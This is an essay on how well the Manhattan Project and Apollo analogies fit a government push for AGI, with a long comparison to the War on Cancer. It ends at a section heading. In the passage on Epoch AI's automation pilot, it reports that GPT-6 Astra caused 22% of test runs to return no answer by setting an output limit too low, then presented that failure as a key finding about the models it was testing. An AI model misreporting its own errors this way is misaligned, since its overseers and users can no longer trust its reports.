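# Where the Manhattan Project and Apollo Analogies Fit and Fail for Artificial General Intelligence

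## What were the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and why are they invoked for AGI?

The Manhattan Project was the United States Army's secret program, from 1942 to 1946, to build the first atomic bombs. The Apollo program, funded from 1960 to 1973, was the National Aeronautics and Space Administration's (NASA) public effort to land astronauts on the Moon. Both were megaprojects, which are very large, time-limited efforts that a government funds and directs toward one stated goal. Since late 2024, several American officials and analysts have proposed one or the other as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all kinds of mental work.

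### The Manhattan Project

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons struck them. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the split, which Frisch named fission, released a great deal of energy. Fission also released more neutrons, so one split might set off others in a chain reaction, which would cause an explosion if unchecked. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with the help of the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb was conceivable and that German physicists were working on uranium. Roosevelt reacted cautiously, as Fehner and Gosling recount in *The Manhattan Project* (2012), and paid for a little research.

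The US government spent only about $15 million on fission between 1939 and 1941, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, and the scientists in charge of American war research, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, doubted that a bomb justified much more. British work changed their minds. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need far less enriched uranium than people had supposed, though their estimate was too low. In the summer of 1941, the British sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to find out why the Americans were doing so little. Wellerstein thinks the United States could easily have decided not to build a bomb. The German army considered much the same question in early 1942 and judged a bomb feasible, but declined to build one because of the expense, risk and time involved.

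Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor, and final approval that December. In between, the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District, and Brigadier General Leslie Groves took command of it. The hard part was producing fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium-239 that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, while plutonium had to come from reactors that did not yet exist. Groves put the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. J. Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. At its peak in 1944, the project directly employed some 125,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making.

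On July 16, 1945, Los Alamos scientists tested a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert, which exploded with the force of about 21,000 tons of TNT. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on August 9. Japan surrendered on August 14, though scholars still disagree about how large a role the bombs played. A year later, Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to take over the project's plants and laboratories.

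Deborah Stine's Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), puts the Manhattan Project's total cost at $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 prices. Brookings puts it at $1.89 billion through the end of 1945. Both figures are far above the $400 million estimate Roosevelt agreed to when Bush asked for the money in December 1942, according to Wellerstein's *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013).

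### The Apollo program

Apollo also began as a response to a rival. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and Congress created NASA the following year. In April 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space. On May 25, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to fund landing an astronaut on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth before the decade ended. Kennedy's reasons were mainly political, but his deadline had some basis in engineering, because NASA had already studied the flight and told him that a landing was feasible by 1967 with enough funding.

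NASA, a civilian agency, ran the program in full public view and contracted out most of the work. Its own staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, while the number of contractor employees on the program rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*.

Robotic probes scouted the lunar surface, and the two-man Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966 let astronauts practice docking and spacewalks. Engineers meanwhile built the Saturn V rocket and a three-part spacecraft that included a lander for two astronauts. A fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967. Apollo 8 circled the Moon in December 1968, and on July 20, 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin of Apollo 11 walked on it. Five more crews landed, the last on Apollo 17 in December 1972.

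Estimates of Apollo's cost vary with what they include. NASA told Congress in 1973 that the total was $25.4 billion, according to Casey Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*. Stine gives $19.4 billion, also from NASA. Dreier's later tally for the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, came to $25.8 billion, made up of $20.6 billion in direct costs and $5.2 billion for facilities, tracking and overhead. Stine's lower figure therefore probably covers little beyond the direct costs. Including Gemini and the robotic probes brings the lunar effort to $28 billion. Inflation-adjusted figures differ even more. The Planetary Society's *Project Apollo* gives roughly $257 billion in 2020 dollars, while Stine gives $98 billion in 2008 dollars, and much of that gap must come from the choice of price index. On Stine's figures, which treat both programs alike, Apollo cost more than four times as much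 as the Manhattan Project, although each took about 0.4% of the economy in its peak year.

### AGI and the firms that pursue it

AGI has no agreed test. Writers often discuss it together with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. The organizations closest to building either are frontier firms, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that explicitly aim to build systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks.

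To train a large model, a firm has a neural network predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text and other data, while software adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Later rounds of training reward the model for giving useful answers and completing tasks successfully. Training one of the most advanced models takes many thousands of advanced chips and produces a file of weights that anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run.

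### Who invokes the projects

Calls for a new Manhattan Project predate the AI boom. Wellerstein searched Google's collection of scanned books and found that the phrase was rare during the Cold War and spread only after the Soviet Union fell. By 2013 he was seeing a new call almost every week, for Manhattan Projects on cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements.

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published on November 19, 2024, recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of its key recommendations, and all twelve commissioners voted for the report. The report defines AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but adds that they "would surpass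 the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence.

The commissioners proposed more modest measures than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. They wanted the executive branch to have authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority grade, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. They did not propose a secret laboratory or an Army district. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He also brought up the space race and Apollo in the same answer.

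At a news conference in Oak Ridge on February 28, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," according to WPLN, a Tennessee public radio station. His announcement concerned nuclear power, mainly to supply electricity for AI. Later that year, President Donald Trump's order for the Genesis Mission, a federal program to use AI in science, drew the Manhattan comparison again, while Scientific American used Apollo in its headline, *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*. Some analysts prefer Apollo on principle. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, want a public, civilian program instead of a secret, military one.

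The main skeptics include Wellerstein, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024), Martin and Halina in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, and the nuclear policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. The others are Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, whose joint paper Fortune (2025) reported.

"Manhattan Project" has meant a set of purchasing powers, a power-plant policy and a science program within little more than a year. All three uses appeal to speed, scale and a race that America won. Martin and Halina argue that this appeal is the purpose of such comparisons. They write that people who cite an iconic success borrow its authority and its promise of success, and that the comparison then narrows what everybody thinks to ask about the new technology.

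### How to test the analogy

The argument that AGI needs a Manhattan Project has three steps, which usually go unstated: the original project had some feature, that feature helped to produce a bomb in three years, and an AGI project could have the same feature and so achieve a similar result. Any of these steps can be wrong. For example, one feature of the original project was fear of a rival. American scientists in 1942 believed that Germany might be ahead of them, and this belief set the project's pace, but Germany had by then decided against a full bomb program. The case is therefore decent evidence of how fast a frightened government can move, but no evidence of what happens to the country that comes second, since Germany was not really competing.

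Two projects are also a tiny sample, and people remember them because they worked. The Manhattan Project barely succeeded in time. By the summer of 1945 it had enough material for three bombs, including the test device, and Wellerstein thinks a delay of a few more months could have left it without a bomb before the war ended. If that had happened, officials might now cite the project as a warning about waste.

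In 2009, some policymakers wanted a Manhattan Project or an Apollo program for energy. Stine's report compared the original programs with federally funded energy research since the 1973 oil embargo. Its four criteria, which can also serve as a starting point for AGI, were funding, perceived threat, clarity of goal, and who the customer is.

Funding separates the Manhattan Project and Apollo from energy research less sharply than the other three criteria do. Energy research cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, almost as much as the bomb and the Moon landings together. In its best years, 1975 to 1980, it received about $7 billion a year, which matched Apollo's average and exceeded the Manhattan Project's $4 billion, though it was a much smaller share of federal spending than either. The bomb responded to a military threat and Apollo to a Cold War one, whereas the energy threat was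 largely economic. Groves had to produce a bomb and NASA had to land a crew and bring it back, but the energy programs had to diversify supply, protect the environment and make products that would sell, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The government was itself the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, but new energy technology had to find buyers.

Stine's criteria need some care. NASA had five official goals for Apollo, including preeminence in space and scientific exploration of the Moon, so the program looks single-minded partly because one goal was much easier to check than the rest. The criteria also omit secrecy, ownership and safety, which hardly came up in the energy debate but come up constantly with AI. Still, they are a quick way to see where the case for an AGI project is stronger and weaker. Advocates can point to China as a perceived threat, as Germany and the Soviet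 Union once were. The customer criterion is harder for them to meet, because frontier firms already sell to businesses and the general public, and the government is one buyer among many.

A comparison can fail some of these tests and still be worth making. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology. The researchers are well aware that AI differs from nuclear technology in being software, hard to detect, led by private companies, fast-changing, and useful across the whole economy. Hatz found that they use the nuclear case in three ways that do not depend on a close match. Some borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into a theory of how rival states might deter each other from racing to superintelligence. Others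 look for warnings. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority, failed, and one reading is that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Any AI treaty drafted by the leading country would run the same risk. Still others cite the boldness of the 1940s proposals to get a hearing for equally bold ones now.

Hatz's conclusion is persuasive about scholarship, although the selection of works favored it. The review included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI from it, and people who thought the comparison useless would seldom have written one. It also covers nuclear history as a whole, from the discovery of fission to arms control treaties, so the Manhattan Project is only a part of it and Apollo hardly appears. The review gives the Commission little support either.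 A warning can still be valid when two cases differ greatly, and sometimes the difference is the lesson. A recommendation that Congress fund something like the Manhattan Project, in the hope of a similar success, requires a much closer match, because the features that made the original succeed would have to be present in AGI development or be things a government could supply.

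## Does AGI have a finish line, as the bomb and the Moon landing did?

Martin and Halina note that after the Trinity nuclear test in July 1945, everyone on the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded. Apollo 11 was almost as conclusive. Kennedy had asked for a landing and a safe return, so Apollo met that goal only when the crew splashed down on July 24, 1969, four days after the landing.

A crash program needs this clarity more than ordinary research does, because it commits large sums before anyone knows which work will succeed. Groves could judge a proposed plant by whether it would produce bomb material sooner, and NASA could judge a design by whether it helped get a crew to the Moon and back in time. A plain goal also gives funders a point at which to stop and makes it hard for contractors to claim success early. Both programs turned a threat into a concrete goal, but the Congressional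 Research Service report found that energy research had not. The War on Cancer also lacked a concrete goal.

The goals were clear partly because they were narrow. The Trinity test proved that a plutonium bomb would explode, but not that it would end the war. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had never had a full test. Advocates of an AGI project want to turn fear of a Chinese lead into an order to reach AGI first. Officials can carry out that order only if they can tell when they have reached AGI.

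### The science in 1942 and the science now

In a 2019 paper, Martin, a historian of science, and Halina, a philosopher of science, argue that the bomb builders had ready science and a tightly constrained problem, and that AGI lacks both advantages. By 1942 physicists could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear research, and the project needed little new physics. People could state its hard problems exactly: how to separate enough uranium-235, how to make enough plutonium, and how to detonate the plutonium, which would not work in the simple design that brought two pieces of uranium together. Martin and Halina could find no such list for AGI, because nobody understood the principles behind intelligence in people, animals or machines.

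They slightly overstate the readiness. Fission had been discovered only three years before Roosevelt gave his tentative approval, and Frisch and Peierls had underestimated the uranium required. But they were at least estimating the right quantity, and better measurements could correct their figure.

The paper's other three points concern the project's circumstances. First, refugee scientists from Central Europe had joined a young generation of American physicists, and the war let the government put almost everyone with the relevant skills on one job. Second, the project cost about $30 billion in 2019 money, which the paper treats as a sum that states rarely commit to one technical project in peacetime. Congress, for example, canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993 after its cost reached $12 billion. Third, the people building the bomb feared that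 Hitler would get one first.

The point about money is out of date. In 2019 no government's AI program came near the Manhattan Project's budget, and Martin and Halina thought the world might take several decades to spend that much on AI. Several technology companies now each spend more than $30 billion a year on data centers and chips.

Their doubts about the method have held up almost as poorly. They warned that crash funding is much riskier when the principles are unknown. Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher in Iceland, made the same objection more fiercely in 2024. His *Laughable Madness* compares an AGI project to a Manhattan Project for alchemy in the 1100s, since AI has no theory of intelligence to match the physics of 1942. He predicted a "linear and disappointing continuation" of existing AI, but in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis,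 a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) recounts.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Four techniques had kept working: training on huge amounts of data, rewarding models for success, giving them more computing time to answer, and adding software that lets them act as agents. Professional forecasters and AI researchers had underestimated the progress, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

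AI developers have a method that works but not much of a theory, which is not unusual in engineering. Steam engines ran for a century before anyone worked out thermodynamics. But without a better theory, developers cannot calculate how much training would produce AGI or list what remains to be done, although they can extend a trend line on a benchmark. Physicists in 1942, by contrast, could roughly calculate how much uranium a bomb would need.

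The remaining points hold up to different degrees. AI experts still work for competing companies, and those companies have similar AI capabilities. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, ranked Anthropic and OpenAI joint first on an index of AI capabilities in October, with Google just behind. Rivalry with China has brought some of the urgency that was missing in 2019, though nothing like the fear of losing a world war. The point about a constrained problem still holds almost entirely, and it matters most here because neither money nor a working method can provide a definition of success.

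### What would count as AGI?

The test for a narrow system is usually obvious, such as beating the best human chess player. People who build general systems have proposed several quite different tests.

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's distinction between minimal and full AGI. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence lies beyond that. Legg expects three to six years to pass between minimal and full AGI. A program ordered to build "AGI" could therefore have two finish lines separated by as much time as the entire Manhattan Project, which lasted about four years.

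Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a bar close to Legg's full AGI. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. This is the closest anyone has come to a Trinity test for AGI, since the examiners already know the answer. *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens*, an article in the German science magazine Spektrum, reports that researchers are already studying whether models trained only on historical knowledge can retrace great discoveries.

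Hassabis's test has problems. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers normally train on, so a model might fail only because it had too little training data. Almost every human would fail too, so a system could fail the test and still do most office work. A system could also rediscover relativity and still be very bad at running a payroll.

Researchers also disagree about whether language models could pass it. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that they could not. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, distinguishes abduction, which invents a new explanation, from deduction, which derives consequences from premises, and induction, which generalizes from many observations. He grants that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest. But Einstein had too few observations to generalize from, so he had to reach those assumptions by abduction, which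 Zahavy thinks the structure of language models rules out. The Riemann proof is not evidence against this argument, because proof is deduction. But VentureBeat also lists a candidate framework for quantizing gravity among the results that AI helped produce in the same ten days, and that is much more like proposing new premises. Although human researchers still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies, Zahavy's claim looks less secure than it did in January.

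Another approach is to define AGI by a score. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues set out such a framework in *A Definition of AGI*, and Khoja and Hiscott (2025) wrote in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that AI was already halfway there by that measure. In a later note on that article, Khoja gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Officials could write such a number into a contract, but somebody has to choose it, and a system that scores 95 can do hardly anything that a system scoring 94 could not. By contrast, a lump of uranium can sustain a chain reaction only if it reaches critical mass.

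A near-perfect score has not settled whether AGI has arrived either. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on the test ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived. But the team that runs ARC-AGI-3 cautioned that such a score does not prove general intelligence, according to the software company MindStudio. The team called the result a step change in interactive reasoning specifically. The Trinity test left no comparable dispute about whether the atomic bomb worked.

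### The same models on different measures

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, shows how much the choice of measure matters. One measure, the Remote Labor Index, gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

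The research group Epoch AI drew tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met that standard on any task. Of the two models in the title, Fable 5.2 did better, averaging about 82%. The table also includes GPT-6 Astra, whose Epoch figures come from an earlier round in October.

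| Measure | What counts as success | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A whole project at least as good as a professional's | 41.3% | about 21% |
| Epoch AI tasks, average score | Each item on the grading rubric | about 82% | 65% |
| Epoch AI tasks, employee standard | A whole task that Epoch could accept | none | none |

In the same month, therefore, Fable 5.2 did most of what Epoch looks for, equaled a professional on two in five freelance projects, and could not replace an Epoch employee on any task in the study. Even within Epoch's study, the answer depends on whom the model is compared with, because two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, but not an employee, at analyzing a data center.

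The average and the pass rate differ so much because one bad mistake can spoil an otherwise good piece of work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in the October round in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and Astra reported this as a key finding about the models. A supervisor would have to catch this error before using any of the work.

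Epoch's zero also needs careful interpretation, since Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task that AI masters, its results will keep suggesting that AI has not arrived. New tests have a similar effect. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law and biology, and the best model scored 12%.

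Even on a single measure, the finish date depends on the success rate required. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about 27-fold between October 2025 and November 2026. If they kept growing at that rate, the best agent would pass 50% around the end of 2026, 90% in the late summer of 2027 and 99% in the middle of 2028. The trend may well not last, and the dates are only an illustration, but on this projection agents would go from completing most projects to completing nearly all of them in about a year and a half.

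In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, used his own working definition of AGI: an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He concluded that Fable 5.2 "almost" met it. He asked the model to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and it did what he thought would have taken people months, with no major errors that he could find. But its first version was accurate and joyless, its second was a children's game, and it did not detect either problem. Mollick's definition also leaves out physical work and most of what people do in actual jobs. Whether the bomb had exploded was a much clearer question than whether an AI meets a definition like this one.

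### Why there is no device to possess

A better test would not remove the difficulty, because a bomb and an AI system are valuable in different ways. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the value of acquiring nuclear weapons as binary. A country has them or does not, and even the oldest and crudest bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. AI is more like engines or electricity, since its value rises with its performance. A government that owned the first AI system to pass an agreed test might be able to do little that it couldn't do a month earlier.

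The bomb's finish line was a little less clear than this contrast suggests. The United States could build only a few bombs by the summer of 1945, far short of an arsenal, and numbers and delivery mattered for nuclear weapons too. Still, one explosion over a city changed what every other government had to plan for, and no AI release has done that.

Much of AI's value also comes from wide use, which takes time and happens mostly outside government. Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison than the bomb. The grid began in the private sector and spread piece by piece while people argued over what form it should take and who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. No single day marked the arrival of electricity. If AI is similar, a country could reach AGI first and gain less from it than a rival whose companies and army made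 better use of a slightly weaker system. AI is already a commercial product, so its spread is well under way.

### Could automated research produce a single event?

Supporters of a race can reply that all this describes AI only while people do most of the research. Once AI systems can do AI research, each better system would speed up work on the next. The first firm or country to get there might gain a large lead within months, and its rivals would then face something much like a bomb. The same AI Frontiers article concedes that superintelligence could have a binary effect if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, although it calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. That possibility has become less remote since then. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described GPT-6 Astra as the automated AI research intern he had wanted.

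Suppose one firm is four months ahead of another when its AI doubles the speed of its research. In the next four months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in eight at the old pace. The second firm then reaches the same point and speeds up in the same way. It is still four months behind, but the gap in what the two firms' systems can do has doubled. With a much larger speed-up, the same four months could separate an ordinary research assistant from a superintelligence. The argument therefore depends on how much progress the leader makes during its head start, and on whether it uses that time to stop the other firm from catching up.

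The public evidence so far favors gradual change. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) looked at the length of programming task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. That length had historically doubled about every 210 days, growing roughly 3.3-fold a year. In 2025 it was doubling about every 135 days, a rate of 6.5-fold a year. Greenblatt saw this faster progress but no very large jumps.

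No firm has taken a clear lead in public either. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Astra ahead in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering. According to Epoch AI's Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index, since January 2026. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

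Evidence like this cannot rule out a sudden lead, because people who expect one do not expect it until AI does most of the research. If they are right, the gap between first and second place should then widen in capability, even if it stays the same in months. A four-month lead that once meant 8 points would come to mean 20 or 30, and doubling times would keep shrinking after AI had taken over most of the work. If the gradual view is right, something else, such as the supply of chips for experiments, would limit progress, and rivals would stay within reach. Released models show only part of this, since a firm can use a better one internally for months first. Assessments from inside the firms would be more informative, and they have begun. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) mentions one that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published on November 5, 2026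 about how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

Even a sudden lead would differ from the Trinity test, because the leading firm might recognize the turning point only months later, from its own research records, and other governments might learn of it later still. The lead might not last, either. Despite its clear technical success, the United States lost its monopoly on the bomb about four years after Trinity. A government that wanted a finish line could choose "AI that runs a frontier firm's research for six months without human researchers", which is much easier to check than AGI. Reaching it would show that the feedback loop had started, but not that the country had gained anything from it.

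## What happens to a crash program whose goal is ill-defined?

In the 1970s the United States tried to repeat in medicine the success of the bomb and the Moon landing. President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and the research program it expanded became known as the War on Cancer. Cancer is a family of about a hundred diseases, and "conquering" it could mean curing patients, preventing new cases or reducing deaths, each of which calls for different work. The program is almost 55 years old, long enough to show the problems a vague goal causes.

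### How cancer became a moonshot

The campaign began with Mary Lasker, a philanthropist whose husband had died of cancer in 1952. She had lobbied for medical research for years through friends in Congress, but by 1969 she had lost her most powerful allies there and research budgets had almost stopped growing. Richard Rettig's *Cancer Crusade* (1977) describes how she found a new approach in a book by Solomon Garb, a doctor who wanted the government to make a cure for cancer a national goal. Garb believed the space program had benefited enormously from having a clear goal, and he treated a cure for cancer as the same kind of goal.

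On December 9, 1969, a committee Lasker had helped found ran full-page newspaper advertisements headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." According to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*, she paid for them. The advertisements quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, who thought a cure was very close and that the country lacked only the will, the money and the kind of planning that had put a man on the Moon. They proposed conquering cancer by the nation's 200th birthday, in 1976. The following summer, both houses of Congress unanimously adopted a resolution that called the conquest of cancer a national crusade "to be accomplished by 1976". According to Rettig, nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute or the American Cancer Society called this preposterous, and the scientists kept quiet too.

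The Senate also appointed a panel of consultants under Benno Schmidt, an investment banker. Its staff director came from the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor program. The panel proposed an independent cancer agency, a comprehensive national plan, and a budget that would reach $800 million to $1 billion a year by 1976. Its members could not agree whether officials should direct research at chosen targets or let scientists follow their own ideas. One member told Rettig that "the staff was hot for a Manhattan Project" while the basic scientists were on the defensive, so the panel "fudged the issue" and asked for enough money to do both.

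The panel's scientific report listed 103 promising areas of research, from viruses to immunology, whereas the bomb project had only a few main technical problems. But a narrower list would have lost the panel support, because each area it dropped had scientists and patients behind it. The final bill passed the Senate 85 to 0.

Nixon had adopted the comparison in his State of the Union address in January 1971. According to the National Cancer Institute's page on the *National Cancer Act of 1971*, he asked for an extra $100 million and for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon".

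### The objection that the science was missing

That March, John Cooper, president of the Association of American Medical Colleges, told a Senate subcommittee that cancer researchers had nothing like the scientific understanding behind the Manhattan Project and the space program. He expected progress to come from research across all of biology, often in fields with no obvious connection to cancer. Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, compared the plan to attempting a Moon landing without Newton's laws of gravity, according to Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push*.

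Cooper's members had an interest in the outcome. Senator Edward Kennedy, who sponsored the bill, got him to agree that medical schools depended heavily on federal research grants, and Cooper feared that a separate agency would prefer contracts for directed research. But the panel's own scientific report supported him. Rettig found that it repeatedly mentioned gaps in knowledge and did little to show that major advances were imminent. Even Schmidt later agreed about the science, saying in a 1995 recollection that appears in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* that the panel had known it needed basic research before it could hope for cures, although the public language suggested otherwise. He was defending his own record more than twenty years later, but the panel's report had asked for ample basic research.

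Critics persuaded Congress to keep the National Cancer Institute inside the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for medical research, but not to scale back the program's ambitions. The National Cancer Act let the institute send its budget request directly to the White House and had the president appoint its director. It also created a three-member panel to monitor the program for the president and authorized fifteen new cancer centers.

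### What the money bought

Congress raised the National Cancer Institute's appropriation from $233 million in fiscal 1971 to $815 million in fiscal 1977. *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016), published by the Fred Hutch cancer center in Seattle, says that the National Cancer Act injected nearly $1.6 billion over three years. Congress authorized that sum for fiscal 1972 to 1974, but on Rettig's figures it appropriated only about $1.4 billion, and much of that would have gone to cancer research without the Act.

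The cancer institute's share of NIH research money rose from about 20% in 1971 to 35% in 1976. Over the same period, the budget of the NIH institute most closely identified with basic biology went from $160 million to $187 million, which was a cut after inflation. This was odd if ignorance of basic biology was the main obstacle, though the cancer institute also funded some basic research.

Cancer had not been cured by the 1976 bicentennial. Whether the program was succeeding depended on the measure, and it still does. The figures below come from the American Cancer Society's annual report, *Cancer Statistics 2026* (Siegel and colleagues, 2026), except for the 1970 count, which a senator gave in a speech.

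| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | about 330,000 (1970) | about 626,000 (forecast for 2026) |
| Five-year survival | 49% (diagnosed 1975–1977) | 70% (diagnosed 2015–2021) |
| Age-adjusted death rate | peak in 1991 | 34% below the peak (2023) |

The number of cancer deaths has almost doubled, largely because there are more Americans and they are older. The five-year survival rate has risen greatly, but it can rise without anyone living longer. A man who dies of cancer at 70 counts as a death within five years if doctors find the tumor when he is 67, but as a survivor if a scan finds it when he is 64. Scans also find slow tumors that would never have harmed anyone, and counting these patients raises the survival rate. Siegel and colleagues therefore prefer the death rate as a measure of progress. Adjusting it for age removes the effect of an aging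 population.

On that measure the program looked bad for a long time. In 1986 John Bailar and Elaine Smith published the best-known attack on it, *Progress against Cancer?*, in the New England Journal of Medicine. They found that the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined had risen between 1950 and 1982, and concluded that the country was losing the war on cancer. They wanted research to shift its emphasis from treatment to prevention. Defenders of the program replied that the combined rate hid real gains against some cancers, especially in younger patients, because deaths from lung cancer had risen so much. Siegel and colleagues support this explanation, attributing most of the century's rise to lung cancer in men who smoked. But it also supported Bailar and Smith's argument, because smoking was a problem for prevention, not for the search for a cure.

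The cancer death rate began to fall five years after their article. Siegel and colleagues estimate that 4.8 million fewer Americans died of cancer between 1991 and 2023 than would have died if the rate had stayed at its peak. They attribute this to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, in proportions that vary by cancer. The lung cancer death rate among men has fallen by 62% since 1990, mainly because fewer men smoke. Breast cancer mortality has fallen by 44% since 1989, and a study they cite attributes three-quarters of that decline to treatment and the rest to screening. For chronic myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, new drugs raised five-year survival from 22% to 70%. Treatment has also contributed more in recent years. Better survival at each stage of disease prevented nearly 174,000 deaths from 2010 to 2019.

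The War on Cancer accounts for only part of this. Smoking fell because of warnings, taxes and changing habits, and had little to do with laboratories looking for cures. The program deserves more credit for the newer drugs, which came out of decades of research on how cells grow and divide. Craig Thompson, then the head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer center, said the Act had paid for the tools of cell and molecular biology behind these advances. He may well be right, but the center is not neutral, since Schmidt and several others on the Senate panel came from it. The government had been funding cancer research since 1937 and would have continued without the Act, so nobody knows how much sooner the drugs arrived because of it.

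### What a vague goal did to the program

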